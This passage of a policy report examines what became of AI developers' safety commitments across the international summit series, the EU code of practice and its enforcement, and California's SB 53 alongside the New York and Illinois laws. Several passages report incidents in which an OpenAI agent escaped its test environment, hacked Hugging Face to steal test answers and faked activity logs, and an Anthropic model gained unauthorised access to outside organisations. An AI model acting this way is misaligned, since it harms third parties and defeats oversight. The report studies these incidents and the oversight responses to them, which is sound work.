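The summit could have kept the older agenda alongside India's, with companies both promising usage data and reporting on their frameworks. But it gave no government a formal occasion to ask for those reports. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same month that it signed the New Delhi commitments, and did not have to explain the change to the governments that had received the original promise. Civil society groups might have raised the subject, but Hickok and colleagues report that the organisers kept them out on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and company leaders attended. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) presents the companies' business deals at the summit as the main change since the series began.

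### Why promises get lost between summits

The Oxford Martin group published *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, a follow-up to the 2025 memo, on 15 July 2026. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) welcome the wider participation in Paris and New Delhi, but argue that host-driven agendas, an ad hoc secretariat and informal governance have limited the series' long-term effect on policy.

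Each host decides what its summit will discuss. A government that puts money and prestige into a summit wants results of its own, and it gains little by asking companies about promises they made to someone else. The 2025 memo had warned that hosts might neglect continuing work that was not a priority for them. Paris was the first summit that Britain did not help host. The move from Bletchley to Seoul had gone better partly because Britain co-hosted the second summit and could build on its own work.

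The series also has no permanent staff. A secretariat would normally keep records, remind participants of deadlines and tell the next host what is still outstanding. According to Velasco and colleagues, when each country assembles its own team, record-keeping becomes irregular and knowledge can be lost. In March 2025, no official was responsible for asking Mistral or Zhipu AI where their frameworks were.

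The summits are run informally, with no agreed rules for who belongs, how countries choose a host or what happens to earlier decisions. This hurts organisations outside government most. Hickok and colleagues note that Switzerland confirmed only in New Delhi that it would host the 2027 summit, which left groups with small budgets little time to prepare.

### Proposed remedies and objections to them

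The 2025 memo compared several options for each part of the series and recommended one or a combination of them. The 2026 review repeats the main proposals.

| Part of the series | Proposal | Objection or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participation and scope | One track on advanced AI for a core group, another on the public interest for a wider one | The core group may look like a club of rich countries |
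| Agenda | Three successive hosts agree on a plan covering several years | The most powerful host may dominate, and a fixed plan is slower to change |
| Secretariat | A small team stays from one summit to the next and works with the host's staff | Governments must keep paying for it and coordinating it |
| Work between summits | Technical and ministerial meetings supplement the annual summit | They would add to an already crowded diplomatic calendar |
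| Choice of host | Countries in a chosen region bid two years ahead | Bidding favours countries with more money and can cause political disputes |

In the two-track format, governments would qualify for the first track by criteria such as technical ability or legal authority over leading developers. The memo suggests fifteen countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. The leading AI companies could attend as observers. The host would invite many more countries to the second track and set its agenda.

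None of the fifteen suggested countries is in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile all signed the Bletchley Declaration. Velasco and colleagues answer that a smaller group can reach concrete agreements more easily, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global bodies that deal with AI more broadly. Hickok and colleagues, by contrast, think the summits already separate the people who decide from the people who comment, and they call for "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together.

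A small track has advantages for checking companies' promises, because few governments employ people who can judge whether a safety framework is adequate. But nonprofits and academics have done nearly all the checking of the Seoul commitments so far, and a small track that excluded them would leave out the people most likely to notice a missed deadline.

Separate technical meetings would probably improve follow-up the most. Velasco and colleagues want them partly to track progress on earlier commitments. Had officials met in late 2024, they would have found that only two companies had published a framework since Seoul, and they could have pressed the others while there was still time. A meeting without heads of government also attracts fewer companies seeking contracts. Observer seats for developers would let officials question them directly, although the companies might then try to influence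 how the group measured their progress.

The deeper objection is that stricter rules might weaken political will. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that heads of government committed to the summits partly because there was no institution behind them, which left each host free to shape the meeting to suit its country. Stricter rules might make hosting less attractive and might also drive away the United States, which signed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi but might not accept an international secretariat that publicly graded American companies. Velasco and colleagues therefore propose building the secretariat gradually rather than negotiating a permanent one at the start.

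The 2025 memo itself came from an expert convening, and governments have adopted little of it, though they have announced hosts further ahead. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit with Switzerland and then host in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). One government will thus help run two successive summits, as Britain did in 2023 and 2024, but this does not show that the memo influenced the arrangement.

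### Geneva and the United Nations

Switzerland has spent much of its preparation for the Geneva summit gathering opinions. On 1 April 2026 two of its ambassadors helped moderate a roundtable of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups, whose findings appear in GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). On 6 May the Swiss communications office co-hosted an online workshop with participants from five regions and gave an update on its planning, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Neither Switzerland nor the UAE appears to have promised publicly to review what companies agreed to at earlier summits. Those commitments will be hard to avoid discussing in Geneva, because the New Delhi usage data is due there, as the Seoul frameworks were in Paris.

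The United Nations now has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established by resolution. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The recurring themes CADE identifies include unequal access to AI, human rights, child protection and international cooperation, but none concerns the promises that companies made in Seoul or New Delhi.

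That is unsurprising, because the Dialogue's purpose, as quoted by Aneja and Gupta (2026) in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to provide "an inclusive space" for governments and others to deliberate. It has near-universal membership, which the summits lack, but the Seoul commitments were not transferred to it and it has no evident mandate to enforce them.

After the New Delhi summit, the nonprofit Partnership on AI pledged in *Building Momentum* to record what participants had agreed at all four summits and how far they had carried it out. At the UN meeting in July, it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will document their own actions, and an annual report that will independently assess the evidence (Partnership on AI, 2026). Much will depend on the report, since a company is unlikely to disclose that it has broken a promise. The hub is due to open to the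 public in spring 2027, about two years after the Seoul deadline.

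## The drafting of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

None of the summits gave an official the job of checking whether companies kept their promises, but officials in the European Commission's AI Office do check whether companies comply with the EU's AI law. Many of the detailed rules they apply to frontier developers were drafted between September 2024 and July 2025.

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires all companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document their models and have a copyright policy. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and include those behind ChatGPT. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk" because they could cause harm on a very large scale. These developers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents "without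 undue delay" and keep the models secure.

The Act does not specify which tests are good enough or how many days count as undue delay. Article 56 left those details to a code of practice, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. The code would provide them until formal European standards were ready.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with a plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies, academics and civil society groups had applied to take part. The Office chose thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three produced the chapter on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, who was also chairing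 the International AI Safety Report, led the group on technical safeguards.

In each round, the chairs published a draft and discussed it with the working groups online. Participants could comment during the meetings or in writing within about two weeks, as the European Commission had planned. Model developers also had their own workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, and the chairs drew on the responses when they wrote the first draft.

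The first draft of the code came out on 14 November and drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The Commission released the second draft in December, and the chairs acknowledged that they had had little time and had concentrated on clarifications and essential details. A third draft followed in March 2025, and the final code appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. By then the process had involved more than 1,400 people or organisations, 18 meetings and 1,600 written responses, according to a closing message that the picture industry association CEPIC forwarded to its members.

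The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) names the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley Declaration among its sources. It also follows the structure of the Seoul commitments, from the safety framework to the conditions for not going ahead with a model. The citation is good evidence that the summits influenced the draft, although Article 56 had instructed the drafters to take international approaches into account.

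### Four provisions from first draft to final text

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must address | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation |
| Outside evaluation | "Sufficient" independent testing before deployment | Required, with two exceptions and detailed rules on access |
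| Serious incidents | Report incidents and near-misses, with no deadlines | Deadlines that depend on severity |
| Publication | Frameworks and safety reports, with sensitive parts removed | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk |

The list of risks caused the most public argument. In the first draft, large-scale illegal discrimination had the same status as biological weapons. The third draft moved discrimination and privacy to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes this to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk counts as systemic only if a model's unusually advanced capabilities cause it. Less advanced models can also discriminate, so on that reading discrimination falls outside the mandatory list.

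ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that several members of the European Parliament urged Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, to reject any code that failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that a developer that did not select an optional risk could refuse to give any information about it to European companies that build on its model.

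The chairs did not restore discrimination to the main list. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) shows that the final code still counts harm to fundamental rights among the kinds of systemic risk, but singles out only four risks. The code also no longer lists automated AI research separately, although many companies' frameworks cover it. Civil society groups had fought hard over discrimination but did not get most of what they asked for.

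The rule on outside evaluation became weaker and more precise during drafting. The first draft asked only for "sufficient" testing, a standard that a company could have claimed to meet with almost any arrangement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the final version lets a company skip outside evaluators if it can show that its model is about as safe as an established one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort. When evaluators do take part, the company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and versions with the fewest safeguards.

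The first draft already contained the reasoning behind the two exceptions. Its preamble said that less thorough measures would be enough for a model no more capable than ones already in safe use, and one of its open questions was how the code should allow for an evaluation industry that was still immature. Developers may well have lobbied for the exceptions, but the chairs had been thinking along those lines before participants had a draft to comment on.

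The rules on incident reporting, by contrast, became stricter. The chairs had left the definition of a serious incident open and had set no deadlines for reporting one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the final code requires a company to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure within two days, update its reports, and keep them for at least five years. The overview mentions a duty to report serious incidents but does not mention near-misses.

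The public lost most from the change in what companies must publish. Under the first draft, companies would have published their frameworks and a safety report on each model, except for passages that would reveal trade secrets or increase risk. Under the final code, they publish high-level summaries only when these are needed to reduce risk, and they are exempt if their model is similarly safe to others. The Seoul commitments had at least required a document that anyone could read and criticise.

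The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped the key performance indicators planned for the measures in the first draft. With these indicators, developers would have known what evidence would show they had done enough to comply. Dropping them gave companies more flexibility and left the AI Office to decide case by case what counts as adequate.

### The dispute over access

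Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting while it was under way. From interviews and lobbying papers, they concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code.

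In June 2025 the two groups took a further complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Later that month Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a small number of leading American companies privileged access in the closing stage, after nearly a thousand participants had worked through the drafts.

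The Commission defended the process as inclusive and open to all. Its *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* notes that everyone in the plenary could join the working group discussions. It adds that the chairs planned to invite civil society groups and companies that build on other firms' models to further discussions, but this was in March 2025, five months after the developers' first workshop. In their statement on the final safety chapter, hosted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs wrote that they had drawn on feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. None of this answers the complaint that some participants' comments counted for more than others'.

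Meeting developers separately was defensible, because they run the tests, know which requirements are impractical, and would have to carry out whatever the chairs wrote. They could also refuse to sign, which gave them leverage that nobody else in the process had and that equal speaking time would not have removed. The Commission would have had little use for a code that every frontier developer rejected, but it could still go ahead with one that disappointed a children's rights charity.

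The drafts only partly fit the critics' account. The provisions on discrimination, publication and performance indicators changed in ways companies would have wanted, but the requirements on incident deadlines and evaluators' access became stricter. The chairs do not appear to have disclosed which comments led to which changes, and, as the Brussels mobility panel showed, comparing texts can establish little about causes. The co-chairs of the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act endorsed the final code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*.

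### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. Mistral also signed, although it had never published the framework it promised in Seoul. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the list.

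xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and accused the rest of the code of "overreach". According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, it must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He has a point about outside evaluators, whom the code adds. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to test their models but does not mention outsiders. The AI Office answers that involving them is part of the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. A court may eventually have to choose between these readings.

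### How the code differs from a summit promise

The main difference between the code and the Seoul commitments is that a company that refuses to sign the code still has legal duties. Meta refused and still has every duty in Article 55, while a company that made no commitment at Seoul had no obligation to produce a safety framework. The code is one way of meeting the Article 55 duties, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance through other means. The same applies to a signatory that later withdraws, so Anthropic would still have to satisfy the AI Office if it abandoned the code, whereas it had to explain itself only to the public when it dropped its pause pledge.

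Signing also brings benefits that a summit could not offer. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration saw these incentives as pressure and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, stresses that following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

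Downs and colleagues would expect a demanding agreement to need this kind of backing. But it makes the working groups' influence harder to judge, because the legal duties came from the Act and would have existed without the groups. The drafting process settled which four risks come first, what evaluators can see, and how many days a company has to report an incident. Another group of drafters, or Commission officials working alone, would probably have produced rules on the same subjects with different details. The biologists at Asilomar played a similar role, since NIH had the authority but took much of the text of its first guidelines from them.

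### What signatories changed

xAI offers the best evidence from dates. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported its decision to sign on 31 July. The duties began to apply on 2 August, and xAI's full safety framework, by then six months overdue, is dated 20 August. A legal obligation therefore probably helped to get the document finished, though criticism of Grok 4's release without a safety report may have helped too.

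Apart from xAI's, published texts show little change, and the number of Seoul signatories with a published framework had not risen by mid-2026. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that at the end of July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI described how its existing safety, security and transparency work aligned with the code, but this doesn't establish that the code changed that work.

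Companies may have changed their safety practices more than outsiders can see. Under the code, they send the AI Office a report on the risks of each advanced model. The first draft called for these reports to arrive before the company decided to release the model. The final code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only in some cases, so researchers cannot count the reports or judge their quality as The Midas Project and METR did with the Seoul frameworks. Mistral, for instance, could have given regulators a framework that the public has never seen.

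The reporting procedure had its first serious test in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU of the incident under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post was published. In that case, OpenAI used the procedure, but regulators learned of the hack no earlier than the public did.

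### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, calls the Commission's approach in that period very cooperative. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to make changes and restrict a model's access to the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have an extra year to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

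The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the companies. The Commission also asked more than 30 developers how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

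In October it became public that OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the recipients. The AI Office sent them formal requests because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on a Euronews report. Besides the Hugging Face hack, the Commission was looking into an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. After Bletchley or Seoul, a government that found a company's answers inadequate could only ask again. No fine or order to change a model appears to have followed by early December 2026, so it is too soon to know whether the requests will change what either company does.

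The AI Office is also still working out what parts of the code mean. In November 2024 the chairs asked what makes an outside evaluator appropriate. The Office put a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and published its current views that October in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Under the proposal, evaluators need relevant expertise and must be free of the developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. A week later the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one commitment in the code. It offers a checklist for dividing responsibility within a company among those who oversee risk, own it, monitor it and provide assurance. By then, companies had been signed up to that commitment for more than a year.

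Later amendments to the Act have left these rules largely unchanged. The AI Omnibus package postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. But enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

The original law may contain a more serious limit. Both break-ins happened while the companies were testing their models, and Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their most capable models. If the lawyers are right, the EU can enforce rules about the models companies sell but not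 about those still in the laboratory, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards.

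## California's expert working group and the law that followed

California's experts gave their advice before the state's law passed, whereas the European drafters filled in the details of an existing law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill, asked a group of academics how the state should deal with frontier models, and a year later signed a second bill. The legislature praised the group's work in that bill's opening findings. Few AI convenings have such a clear documented link to a statute, but much of the law came from other sources.

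### The veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. According to committee staff who compared it with its successor (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), the bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a new state board would have issued guidance. If a model killed someone or damaged property, its developer could have owed 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

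Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted," provided they rested on evidence about where the technology was heading.

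Newsom announced at the same time that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers on what those protocols should be, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li was not a neutral choice, since she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024).

### The working group and its report

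Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. They wrote as individuals, and none represented a developer or a campaign group. The group was much smaller and more uniform than the EU's working groups, which had a thousand participants.

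People outside the group could still comment on its draft. Two dozen experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, reviewed it, and on 18 March 2025 the group put it online with a feedback form. The form had five questions, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, one of the published responses. The group received more than 60 responses, and academics, businesses and nonprofits each sent at least a quarter of them.

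The draft had compared AI companies with tobacco and oil companies that withheld damaging research. Some commenters thought this unfair, because AI developers were already publishing safety reports voluntarily. Others complained that the draft never defined an "incident", or doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI. Everyone who wrote about thresholds based on computing power called them flawed, but some still considered them necessary.

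The final report came out on 17 June. It added new evidence of danger, including OpenAI's statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. It also covered in more detail models that companies use only internally and whistleblowers who are not employees. The group summarised the comments without naming the commenters and said it still disagreed with many of the comments. Readers therefore can't tell which changes came from the public, the reviewers or events in the intervening three months.

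The report's central idea was "trust but verify". Companies know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should use their expertise, but other people must be able to check their claims. The report took no position on any bill, so others had to turn its principles into law.

### What SB 53 took from the report

Wiener did so within a month. On 9 July he announced amendments to SB 53, a bill already before the legislature. According to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the new provisions "draw on the recommendations" of the working group. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature cites the report as evidence that the abilities of frontier models could pose catastrophic risks, and declares that the group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". When Newsom signed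 the bill on 29 September, the California Governor's Office (2025) called it "responsive to the recommendations in the report". The group's leaders were slightly more reserved, saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

| The report's advice | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should publish their safety practices and the results of tests before release | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model | Adopted |
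| Companies should disclose where training data comes from and how people use their models | No such duty | Omitted |
| Oversight should cover models that companies use only internally | Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks, normally every three months | Altered |
| Independent outsiders should assess risks, and the law should protect them when they do | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any | Mostly omitted |
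| Legislators should consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, and whether to include contractors | Protects reports of catastrophic danger, but only from employees who work on such risks | Altered |
| Developers should have to report incidents and users should be able to, with a narrow definition at first | Developers have 15 days to report four narrow kinds of incident, and the public may also report | Mostly adopted |
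| Thresholds should not rest on computing power alone or on generic measures of company size, and should be easy to change | Covers models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies above $500 million in revenue; a state department suggests changes each year | Altered |

Some provisions of SB 53 match specific advice from the group. The group advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what older technologies such as search engines already create. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection linked the definition directly to the group's advice.

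On thresholds, the report supported the bill's opponents more than its backers. Three business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted the report's warning that small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had. They argued that SB 53 should therefore stop treating large developers differently. The legislature kept the distinction, and had already raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Both sides evidently saw value in claiming the experts' support.

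### Where the rest of the law came from

Much of SB 53 is a smaller version of SB 1047. The two bills share an author, a computing threshold, whistleblower protections, and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The working group did not recommend such a cluster and treated comments about computing for researchers as outside its scope. Committee staff wrote that SB 53 took inspiration from SB 1047, the EU's AI Act, and the working group's report.

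The bills differ most in what they demanded of companies. SB 1047 would have required particular precautions and forbidden some releases. SB 53 lets companies choose their own precautions but requires them to publish and follow them. That change fits the report. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that the bill carried out the group's principle through disclosure rather than "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

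Lobbying explains most of the late cuts to the bill. Wiener's expanded version from July required independent audits from 2030, but that requirement was gone by 5 September. By then the maximum penalty had also fallen from $10 million to $1 million, contractors had lost their whistleblower protection, and the attorney general could no longer adjust which developers the law covered. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell likewise attributes the weaker text to pressure from the technology industry. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), he argues that the final amendments left too few people covered. The working group had called third-party assessment essential, so its report can't explain the loss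 of the audits.

Newsom's wishes are harder to separate from the group's advice, since he had chosen its leaders and promised some kind of law before they started. But the report did not simply supply the bill he wanted, because SB 53 keeps both features he gave as reasons for the veto. It still covers only models that take enormous computing power to train, and it still ignores how people use them. He probably cared more about how heavy the burden was. If so, the report made it easier for him to sign a lighter bill by the same author without appearing to change his mind. Even then, he was lukewarm. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes his remark that the law "does a little, not enough".

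The companies were also already doing part of what the law required. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". For those companies the law initially required little change, much as the summit's promise required nothing new of Alder. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back on these practices. But SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026, the law's second month in force.

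The working group most likely influenced the form of the law and its chances of being signed more than the subjects it covered. Without the group, Wiener would almost certainly have tried again in 2025, and Newsom might well have vetoed that bill too. Some supporters of SB 1047 instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if Newsom had signed it. A former OpenAI employee told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 1047 "would have sped up state AI policy by about two years". By that comparison the state lost time, but the delay was caused by Newsom's veto rather than by the experts he turned to afterwards.

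### The law in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI revised its safety framework to comply, but the law had little effect on which companies publish frameworks, because the large American developers already did.

The law did give those documents legal force, since a large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the critics in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex read OpenAI's framework correctly, the company had also broken state law. OpenAI blamed ambiguous wording, and companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague when the law enforces them.

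Outsiders cannot count the incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first annual summary, which will name no companies, is not due until January 2027. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". ARI had warned of this in November 2025, arguing that the law provides no systematic check on companies, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

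The attack on Hugging Face that summer exposed a larger gap. Mission Local reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. An official from the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require an injury, a death or an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but the deception must also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. However, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

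The working group is partly responsible for this. It had advised starting with "a tightly defined set of harms" so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, and it emphasized that advice more after the public comments. It also said that agencies should review the definition often and suggested giving them power to widen it. Legislators followed the advice to start narrow, narrowed some categories further in September, and kept for themselves the power to widen the definition.

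Wiener believes SB 1047, his own bill, would have covered the attack. He is not impartial, but the case for the bill's audits has grown stronger. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated the hack, could examine only an 18-day period and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An auditor with a legal mandate could have refused those terms. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

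California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September 2026 as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His department is also monitoring whether AI companies comply with California law in general, so the subpoena is only weak evidence that anyone is enforcing SB 53. At the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill that would go well beyond SB 53 by slowing AI development, as CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports.

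### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Two other states have since passed comparable laws, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits California with inspiring both. Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, and two other members of the working group co-wrote that paper, so they have a stake in its account. The account is also too simple, because New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before Newsom signed SB 53. The working group had also noted that New York and Illinois were considering bills with provisions for published safety protocols and annual outside audits.

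California's influence on New York is clearest in the penalties. The bill that New York's legislators passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, as California's does. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, also as in California. The $1 million cap and the $500 million threshold were both late concessions in Sacramento and did not come from the experts. New York kept its own deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

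Illinois went further on verification. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. No other state had required this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The California report's case for outside assessment may have helped, but the report did not recommend compulsory annual audits, which were already in SB 1047 and in the bills that Illinois and New York were considering.

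CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also groups the three state laws together because they all rely on transparency, frameworks and incident reporting. Companies created the frameworks, and the Seoul summit spread them before the working group published anything. The group's phrase was "trust but verify", and California may end up relying for verification on auditors whom developers hire to comply with Illinois law.

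## Public input run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

SB 53 leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks. Developers also write most of the rules for how their models talk to people, such as whether a chatbot may argue for a political candidate. Since 2022, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public for help with such rules. These exercises ought to have more influence than a summit because the company can act on the advice without anyone else's consent, though it also chooses the question and can ignore the answer.

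### Anthropic's public constitution

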